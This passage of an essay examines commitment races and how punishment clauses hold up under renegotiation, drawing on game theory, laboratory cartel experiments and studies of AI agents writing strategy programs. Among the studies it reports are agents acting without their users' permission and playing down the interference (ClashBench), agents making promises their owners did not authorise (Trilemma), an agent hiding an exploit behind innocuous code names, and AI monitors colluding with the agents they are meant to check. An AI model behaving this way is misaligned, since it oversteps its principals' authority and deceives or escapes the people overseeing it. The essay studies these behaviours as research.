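- If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy opponents at the start, had she thought of them, and follows the plan that would have been best then.

If her answer is 50%, she would have lost 5 on average by daring and 1 by swerving, so she swerves. If it is 5%, she would have lost only 0.5 on average by daring, so she still dares. An ordinary agent would swerve in both cases, because it would consider only its current choice between −1 and −10. The open-minded agent therefore keeps some of its resistance to threats.

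An opponent can exploit this openness. If a normal opponent predicts that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy opponents, he can dare to make her think of them, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also consider an agent that keeps its original plan whenever revising it would make it exploitable, but that agent crashes when the opponent really is crazy. They show that in general no policy can both avoid exploitation and be the best plan according to the agent's revised starting beliefs, and they prefer the exploitable version.

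They leave open when an open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded. One reason might be that other agents find a fixed plan easier to simulate and therefore take it more seriously. In that case, agents would again have an incentive to stop learning before their opponents do.

A frozen program could include a similar exception that lets its owner reopen the code after an important discovery. Someone other than the owner would have to judge whether the discovery was genuine, because any owner facing a darer would want to claim one. Even an honest judge could not prevent the other side from causing a discovery on purpose.

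### Leaving the problem to more capable AI

Some people expect advanced AI systems to solve the problem themselves. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post from April 2025, argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would face no real time pressure, because an agent only has to commit before it learns the other side's commitment. The agent can think as long as it likes about what to demand, provided it does not study or simulate the other side first.

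The post also suggests replacing all-out retaliation with limited penalties. Two agents share a pie, and each commits to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point more of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Because each penalty increases the other, both agents end up with 47% and waste 6% of the pie.

That is a small loss for a small disagreement, but the losses grow quickly. Under the same rule, if both agents demand d%, each ends up with (200 − 3d)%. Demands of 55% leave them with 35% each, 60% leaves 20%, and two thirds leaves nothing. The solution therefore relies on the agents guessing each other's demands well without looking, and the post assumes that superintelligent agents would.

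Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any opponent that bound itself to an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. Yielding would avoid a destructive fight, and it could not have encouraged the ultimatum because the opponent did not know the exception existed. But if agents reason this way, an opponent that blindly binds itself to an ultimatum wins. The author still thought the penalties might stop a small overlap in demands from escalating into disaster.

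DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents to usually avoid catastrophic conflict, but considers the usual arguments for this overconfident. These arguments can lead people to underestimate the value of technical work on the problem. Kokotajlo's point about timing also applies here, since it matters how capable a system is when it commits, not how capable it later becomes. People may also make binding choices for AI systems before those systems can advise them.

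Some preparation has begun. The Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop in February on how AI companies could make safe Pareto improvements more likely, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). Outside participants stressed the need to clarify the concepts and test models for unambiguously bad behaviour.

### Commitments among AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes the power to commit as dual-use. An AI agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can do the same with a threat. Ransomware, for example, becomes more effective if the attacker can guarantee that victims will get their data back after paying.

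They note that a threat may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand it over to an AI agent. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Such a system would leave little chance to correct a mistake. But people may still fail to prevent a mistake when they can intervene. In 2003, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

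Hammond and colleagues recommend limiting where AI agents can make binding commitments and keeping humans involved in high-stakes decisions. They also call for research on agents that can renegotiate commitments fairly and transparently. The calculation for Chicken suggests that such renegotiation should leave both sides with enough to make up for the additional commitments it encourages. In 2025, agents with strong commitment powers were not yet widespread, so there was little direct evidence on how they would behave.

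*ClashBench* (2026) studies AI agents that need a resource on which something else already depends. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs under the default conditions and in 77.7% of runs in which an agent deliberately interfered. They often told the user about the conflict but went ahead without waiting for permission, and some described the interference as temporary or routine. This is indirect evidence about commitment races, because the agents were seizing a resource rather than binding themselves to a threat, but it shows that an agent can recognise a conflict and still act first.

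AI agents also make promises that their owners have not approved. In *Trilemma* (2026), 31 of 180 agents representing employees offered another agent a favour, such as a review or a future good turn. The employees had not authorised these promises, which they would have had to keep. Claude Opus 5 made such offers in 11 of 20 cases and Qwen3.8-Flash in 9 of 20, while GPT-5.6 Sol made none.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) argues that the power to release an agent from a promise should depend on standing, not rank, so a senior colleague to whom the agent owes nothing could not cancel a promise made to someone else. In the paper's simulated workplace, agents could track their promises in a ledger of their own, but where owners can rewrite their agents, someone else would have to keep the ledger.

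## Checking a clause by experiment

Renegotiation theory predicts that players who can talk after an offence will cancel a punishment that hurts them both, and that players who expect this will cheat more often. Laboratory experiments with people suggest that players can cancel such punishments without cheating more often. Experiments with language models that write programs are newer and cover a different part of the question.

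### Forgiveness in a laboratory cartel

In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014), pairs of undergraduates played a game modelled on two firms that could collude on prices. In each of the game's two periods, both players chose a low, medium or high price at the same time. The table shows a player's payoff for each combination of prices.

| Player's own price | Period 1: other low | Period 1: other medium | Period 1: other high | Period 2: other low | Period 2: other medium | Period 2: other high |
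|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 54 | 54 | 30 | 56 | 56 |
| Medium | −24 | 45 | 114 | 4 | 90 | 96 |
| High | −24 | −24 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 120 |

If the players met only for the first period, the only equilibrium would be for both to choose the low price. In the second period, any matching pair of prices is an equilibrium, and both players do best with the high one. They can therefore sustain high prices in the first period by agreeing to choose high again if both comply and low if either cheats. A player who complies gets 60 + 120 = 180. One who cheats by choosing medium gets 114 + 30 = 144 if the other carries out the threat, but 114 + 120 = 234 if the other forgives.

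Letting the players talk between the periods should remove the threat, as in Ray's two-round game, because they would always agree on high prices in the second period.

Participants played up to 20 games, each with a new randomly chosen partner. They could not communicate in the first ten games. By the tenth, 86% chose the low price in the first period and 4% chose the high one. From the eleventh game, five groups played under different rules.

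| Communication allowed | Participants | High prices in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | Almost disappeared |
| Suggested prices for period 1, chosen from a menu | 68 | Rose at first, then almost disappeared |
| The same menu, plus plans for period 2 that depend on period 1 | 74 | Rose at first, then fell to 12% |
| Free chat before period 1 | 64 | Fell until game 17, then recovered to 72% |
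| Free chat before both periods | 76 | Stayed high throughout |

The only group that could renegotiate nevertheless colluded the most. The difference between it and the group that could chat only at the start was statistically significant at the 1% level.

The players forgave, as the theory predicts. After one player had broken an agreement to choose high prices, someone proposed high prices for the second period in 89% of the conversations. In 64% of the pairs with such a proposal, both players then chose high prices. The next table compares the two chat groups, with gains averaged over both periods and given in the experiment's currency.

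| | Chat before period 1 only | Chat before both periods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated players who still chose high in period 2 | 45% | 65% |
| The same, from game 16 onwards | 39% | 75% |
| Average gain from cheating, games 11–12 | 31 | 10 |
| Average gain from cheating, later games | 12 (games 19–20) | 35 (games 15–16) |

If a player who has been cheated either forgives completely or chooses the low price, the threat deters cheating only if the chance of forgiveness is at most 40%. In the group that could renegotiate, nearly 60% of pairs returned to high prices after one player had cheated. The punishment was therefore too weak to make cheating unprofitable, but most players still did not cheat.

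### Why the players did not cheat

Cooper and Kühn attribute this to the opportunity to scold. Most cheated players (73%) reproached their partner, often harshly. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." A reproach doesn't reduce its sender's profits, so the players had no reason to renegotiate it away. They could return to high prices and still make the cheat feel bad.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Of the 76 participants, 56 never received a reproach, and they broke only 2% of their agreements. The other 20 broke 49% and continued at about the same rate after a partner reproached them, so reproaches did not reform them. The prospect of a reproach may have deterred the 56, but grouping participants by whether they were reproached partly guarantees the difference, since people who never cheat give nobody a reason to reproach them.

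The stakes were also small. At the experiment's exchange rate, a player who cheated and was fully forgiven gained about 42 cents. A person might well give up 42 cents to avoid an insult, but that is weak evidence of what someone would do with much more to gain. Cooper and Kühn doubt that the result would carry over to companies, where people decide in groups and may feel more responsible to colleagues than to a competitor.

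Experiments in which players could send only fixed messages give the explanation some support. In a follow-up, Cooper and Kühn let players use the menu again between the two periods, and collusion did not change. In *Credible Communication and Cooperation*, Andersson and Wengström (2012) found that messages before a multi-stage game increased cooperation, but significantly less when players could also communicate during the game. In their working paper, Andersson and Wengström (2011) reported a significant effect only when players could not communicate between the stages. According to Cooper and Kühn, players in a version of this experiment cooperated less when they could renegotiate.

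Renegotiation weakened cooperation in one experiment with fixed messages and made no difference in another, but it was associated with more cooperation when people could write freely. The theory predicts behavior better when players can do little except propose actions. Programs that exchange only code and offers are closer to that situation, although their owners may still write to each other.

### Threats that are too mild

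The same experiment is relevant to drafting a clause. When players could chat only at the start, receiving an explicit threat reduced the chance of cheating by an estimated 26 percentage points. All of these threats were to choose the low price in the second period.

Explicit threats were slightly more common among pairs who could make them from the menu (24%, compared with 18% of pairs who could chat), but 90% of the menu threats named only the medium price. A player who cheats and faces this punishment gets 114 + 90 = 204, more than the 180 for complying. Most menu threats were thus too weak to deter cheating, and players who received one cheated no less often. A test of renegotiation should first confirm that the clause deters cheating when nobody can renegotiate, because otherwise cooperation may collapse for a reason unrelated to forgiveness.

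### Real cartels

Colluding firms also threaten each other explicitly. Cooper and Kühn quote a document from a European wood pulp case in which the Finnish producers' sales organisation promised to respect a Spanish firm's dominance in Spain if that firm raised its prices elsewhere. The organisation also warned that it would reconsider its sales policy in Spain if it heard of prices below $360 again.

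The best-known account of how a cartel dealt with cheating is Genesove and Mullin's 2001 study of the Sugar Institute, an association of American sugar refiners. The study draws on notes from meetings where the refiners established whether a suspicious price cut was cheating. Some firms did cheat, but the others retaliated only to a limited extent, and collusion continued.

As in the laboratory, regular talks went together with mild punishment and lasting cooperation. But the case cannot show whether the chance to renegotiate weakened cooperation, because there is no similar cartel whose members never met to compare it with. The refiners may also have held back because they were unsure who had cheated, rather than because they forgave a known cheat. Cooper and Kühn point out that field evidence of this kind comes from cartels successful enough to be worth prosecuting.

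### Language models that rewrite their programs

Language models can now play the part of owners. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), agents based on the open-weight model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs for two games. The first was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used here and ten rounds per match. The second was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and gain 1 point for each coin they collect. If a player takes a coin of the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

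Each run consisted of ten matches, and the agents wrote a new program before each one. From the second match onwards, an agent could read the opponent's previous program and the history of play. The programs could also read each other's current code while they ran. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did ten runs for each pairing of agents with three different objectives:

- Score-maximising agents tried to get as many points as possible.
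- Cooperative agents also tried to score highly, but without deceiving or harming the opponent.
- Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent whenever this helped them, including through the way they presented their code.

All three types generally scored highest against cooperative agents. The score-maximisers did best in the Coin Game, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma the ranking depended on the pairing. The other two types exploited cooperative agents, but only moderately. Deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents, although they were the only ones to use feints with any frequency.

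The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less after that, but the agents still took their opponents into account. GPT-4o, a second language model, compared each new program and plan with the opponent's previous ones and judged only 9.9% of the strategies in later matches to be independent of them. The agents had begun to respond by rewriting their programs between matches instead of writing programs that responded during a match.

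A punishment clause works less well when the agent responds to an earlier copy of the opponent's program instead of the current one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, many agents settled on versions of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. An opponent can gain 2 points against tit-for-tat by defecting in the tenth and final round, when tit-for-tat has no later round in which to retaliate. A program that reads the opponent's current code could detect this defection in advance.

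To estimate which objective would win in the long run, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which types with above-average payoffs became more common. In the Coin Game, every starting mix ended with only score-maximisers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the starting mix determined which one won. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit-for-tat is easier to program than cooperation on the Coin Game's grid.

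These agents could rewrite their code but had no way to agree to cancel a punishment, since their written plans were private and they could not propose terms. They also collected the points from each match before rewriting, so a successful deviator kept its gain, as in ordinary repeated play. The experiment therefore shows how agents rewrite their code unilaterally between games, but it does not test joint renegotiation or resubmission.

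### How well models read a clause

Whether a program can safely forgive depends on how reliably it or its owner can detect a deviation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this skill separately by giving language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asking whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right in 88% of cases when the researchers had removed comments and replaced the strategies' names, and in 84% when they had also scrambled almost every other name in the code.

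Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catching a deviation was 84%. By the earlier formula, a clause in a single encounter would then deter deviation as long as its owner forgave no more than about 81% of offences. But a model's overall accuracy is not the same as its chance of catching a hostile program. The strategies also came from a public library and were not written to fool a reader. However, o4-mini dates from 2025, and newer models may read code better.

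A deceptive program would be a harder test. In one Coin Game match, an agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and exploit it. It also planned to hide this behind harmless function names and describe the method as a slightly improved simple rule. An owner who reads the names and comments would learn little about what such a program does.

Harmless differences between programs seem to be less of a problem. In another test, the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar ones, without agreeing on a common text. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Two separately written versions of CliqueBot would have defected throughout. But these programs never faced a hostile program, and their instructions suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback,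 so the result does not show that judging similarity protects against exploitation.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to search for the best reply to an opponent's program. The model writes a program, receives feedback on its score and any errors, and revises the code while the opponent's program stays fixed. They report success in coordination games and in a task where agents must gather food together. The method is close to an automated version of the one-sided test, but it would still have to be shown to work in games like Chicken, where the players' interests conflict.

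Duclaux and colleagues found in experiments that giving programs more information about each other can itself increase cooperation. They leave open whether more transparency always helps, because the extra information also changes how the programs behave. They are more worried about cooperation than pleased by it, because in their application AI agents that should be checking each other collude instead. A designer might therefore want to limit what the agents learn about one another.

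In an experiment on resubmission, owners who can read the first programs and submit again learn more than owners who submit only once. If the owners who can resubmit cooperate more, the reason may be this extra information rather than the chance to renegotiate.

### A protocol for testing resubmission

In the experiments above, owners cannot read each other's programs, negotiate and resubmit before the payoffs are fixed. The following protocol, an original proposal, would allow this, using the Prisoner's Dilemma table.

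In each game, the computer picks one owner at random, who has to begin with an agreed program. The other owner can submit the same program or a hostile one. A check catches a hostile program 75% of the time. If the check misses it, the first owner's program cooperates and gets 0 while the deviator gets 5. The agreed program contains the same clause in every condition:

1. Cooperate if the other program matches and the log shows no deviation.
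2. If the log shows that the other owner deviated, accept only a penance. The deviator's program has to cooperate, while this program defects with probability one third and otherwise cooperates.
3. In all other cases, defect.

The conditions differ only in what happens after the check:

- **No resubmission.** Both owners see the programs and the result of the check, but cannot change anything.
- **Free resubmission.** If the check catches a deviation, the owners can exchange messages, and both then submit a final program at the same time. The computer erases the earlier versions, so the log is empty.
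- **Resubmission with a record.** The owners can do the same, but the computer keeps the earlier versions in a log that both programs can read.

To keep the test simple, a second check catches every hostile program among the final submissions, and nobody can freeze a program early. One owner starts with the agreed program and may remove the penance at the second submission. The table shows both owners' expected payoffs if the other owner deviates and both then follow the clause. If the other owner had complied, each would have received 3.

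| Condition | Deviator's expected payoff | Injured owner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No resubmission | 2 | 0.75 |
| Free resubmission, followed by a return to cooperation | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| Resubmission with a record, followed by the penance | 2.75 | 2.75 |

An owner who cares only about points should therefore comply in the first and third conditions and deviate in the second. Four measurements would show whether owners do:

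- **Deviations:** how often the owner with a choice submits a hostile program, including the times when the check misses it.
- **Punishments carried out:** how often a detected deviation ends in defection or a penance. Counting punishments per detected deviation matters because a clause that deters well leaves few offences to punish.
- **Terms after renegotiation:** what each owner expects to get from the final programs.
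- **Payoffs:** the average for each side, including games in which nobody deviated.

Forgiveness is also hard to study when deterrence works, because few players cheat. Cooper and Kühn had only 65 cases of one-sided cheating in the group that could renegotiate. An experimenter could add games in which the computer submits a hostile program in an owner's place, and report those results separately. Human participants would need to know that this can happen, and knowing it may make them more forgiving.

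If 20% of owners deviated without resubmission and 40% with it, an experiment would need about 80 independent pairs of owners in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeated games between the same two owners would not count as independent pairs.

Each condition with resubmission should have one version in which owners can send free text and another in which they can send only programs and offers. If people deviate more in the second version, scolding probably deters some deviation in the first. With language models, the experimenter should use several models and replace the actions' familiar names, since Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner warn that the models may have learned about such games in training. Running each final program against a fixed set of opponents would show what it does without relying on another model's judgement.

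A later version could let the check flag innocent programs as well. *An Experimental Study of Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Embrey, Frechette and Stacchetti, 2016) compares efficiency with renegotiation-proofness in games where players see only an unreliable public signal of what the others did. False alarms would give owners a good reason to forgive, so the experimenter would have to work out whether owners were showing mercy to a deviator or doubted that anyone had deviated.

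Three results together would indicate unravelling: owners deviate more often under free resubmission than without it, most detected deviations end in a return to about 3 points each, and deviators average more than 3. Deviations should also become more common as owners learn that others forgive. If the record then reduced deviations and injured owners kept the penance, that would suggest that easy forgiveness was the cause.

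Fewer punishments alone would not show that renegotiation had undermined the clause, because players in Cooper and Kühn's experiment punished less and still colluded more. If deviators regularly negotiated more than 3 points after the check had caught them, the clause would be failing because of their bargaining power, and changing the severity of the penance would not help unless the injured owner could refuse their terms. If owners deviated more often even though the punishments continued, they would be misjudging the threat, and a clearer clause or more practice should be tried before renegotiation is blamed.
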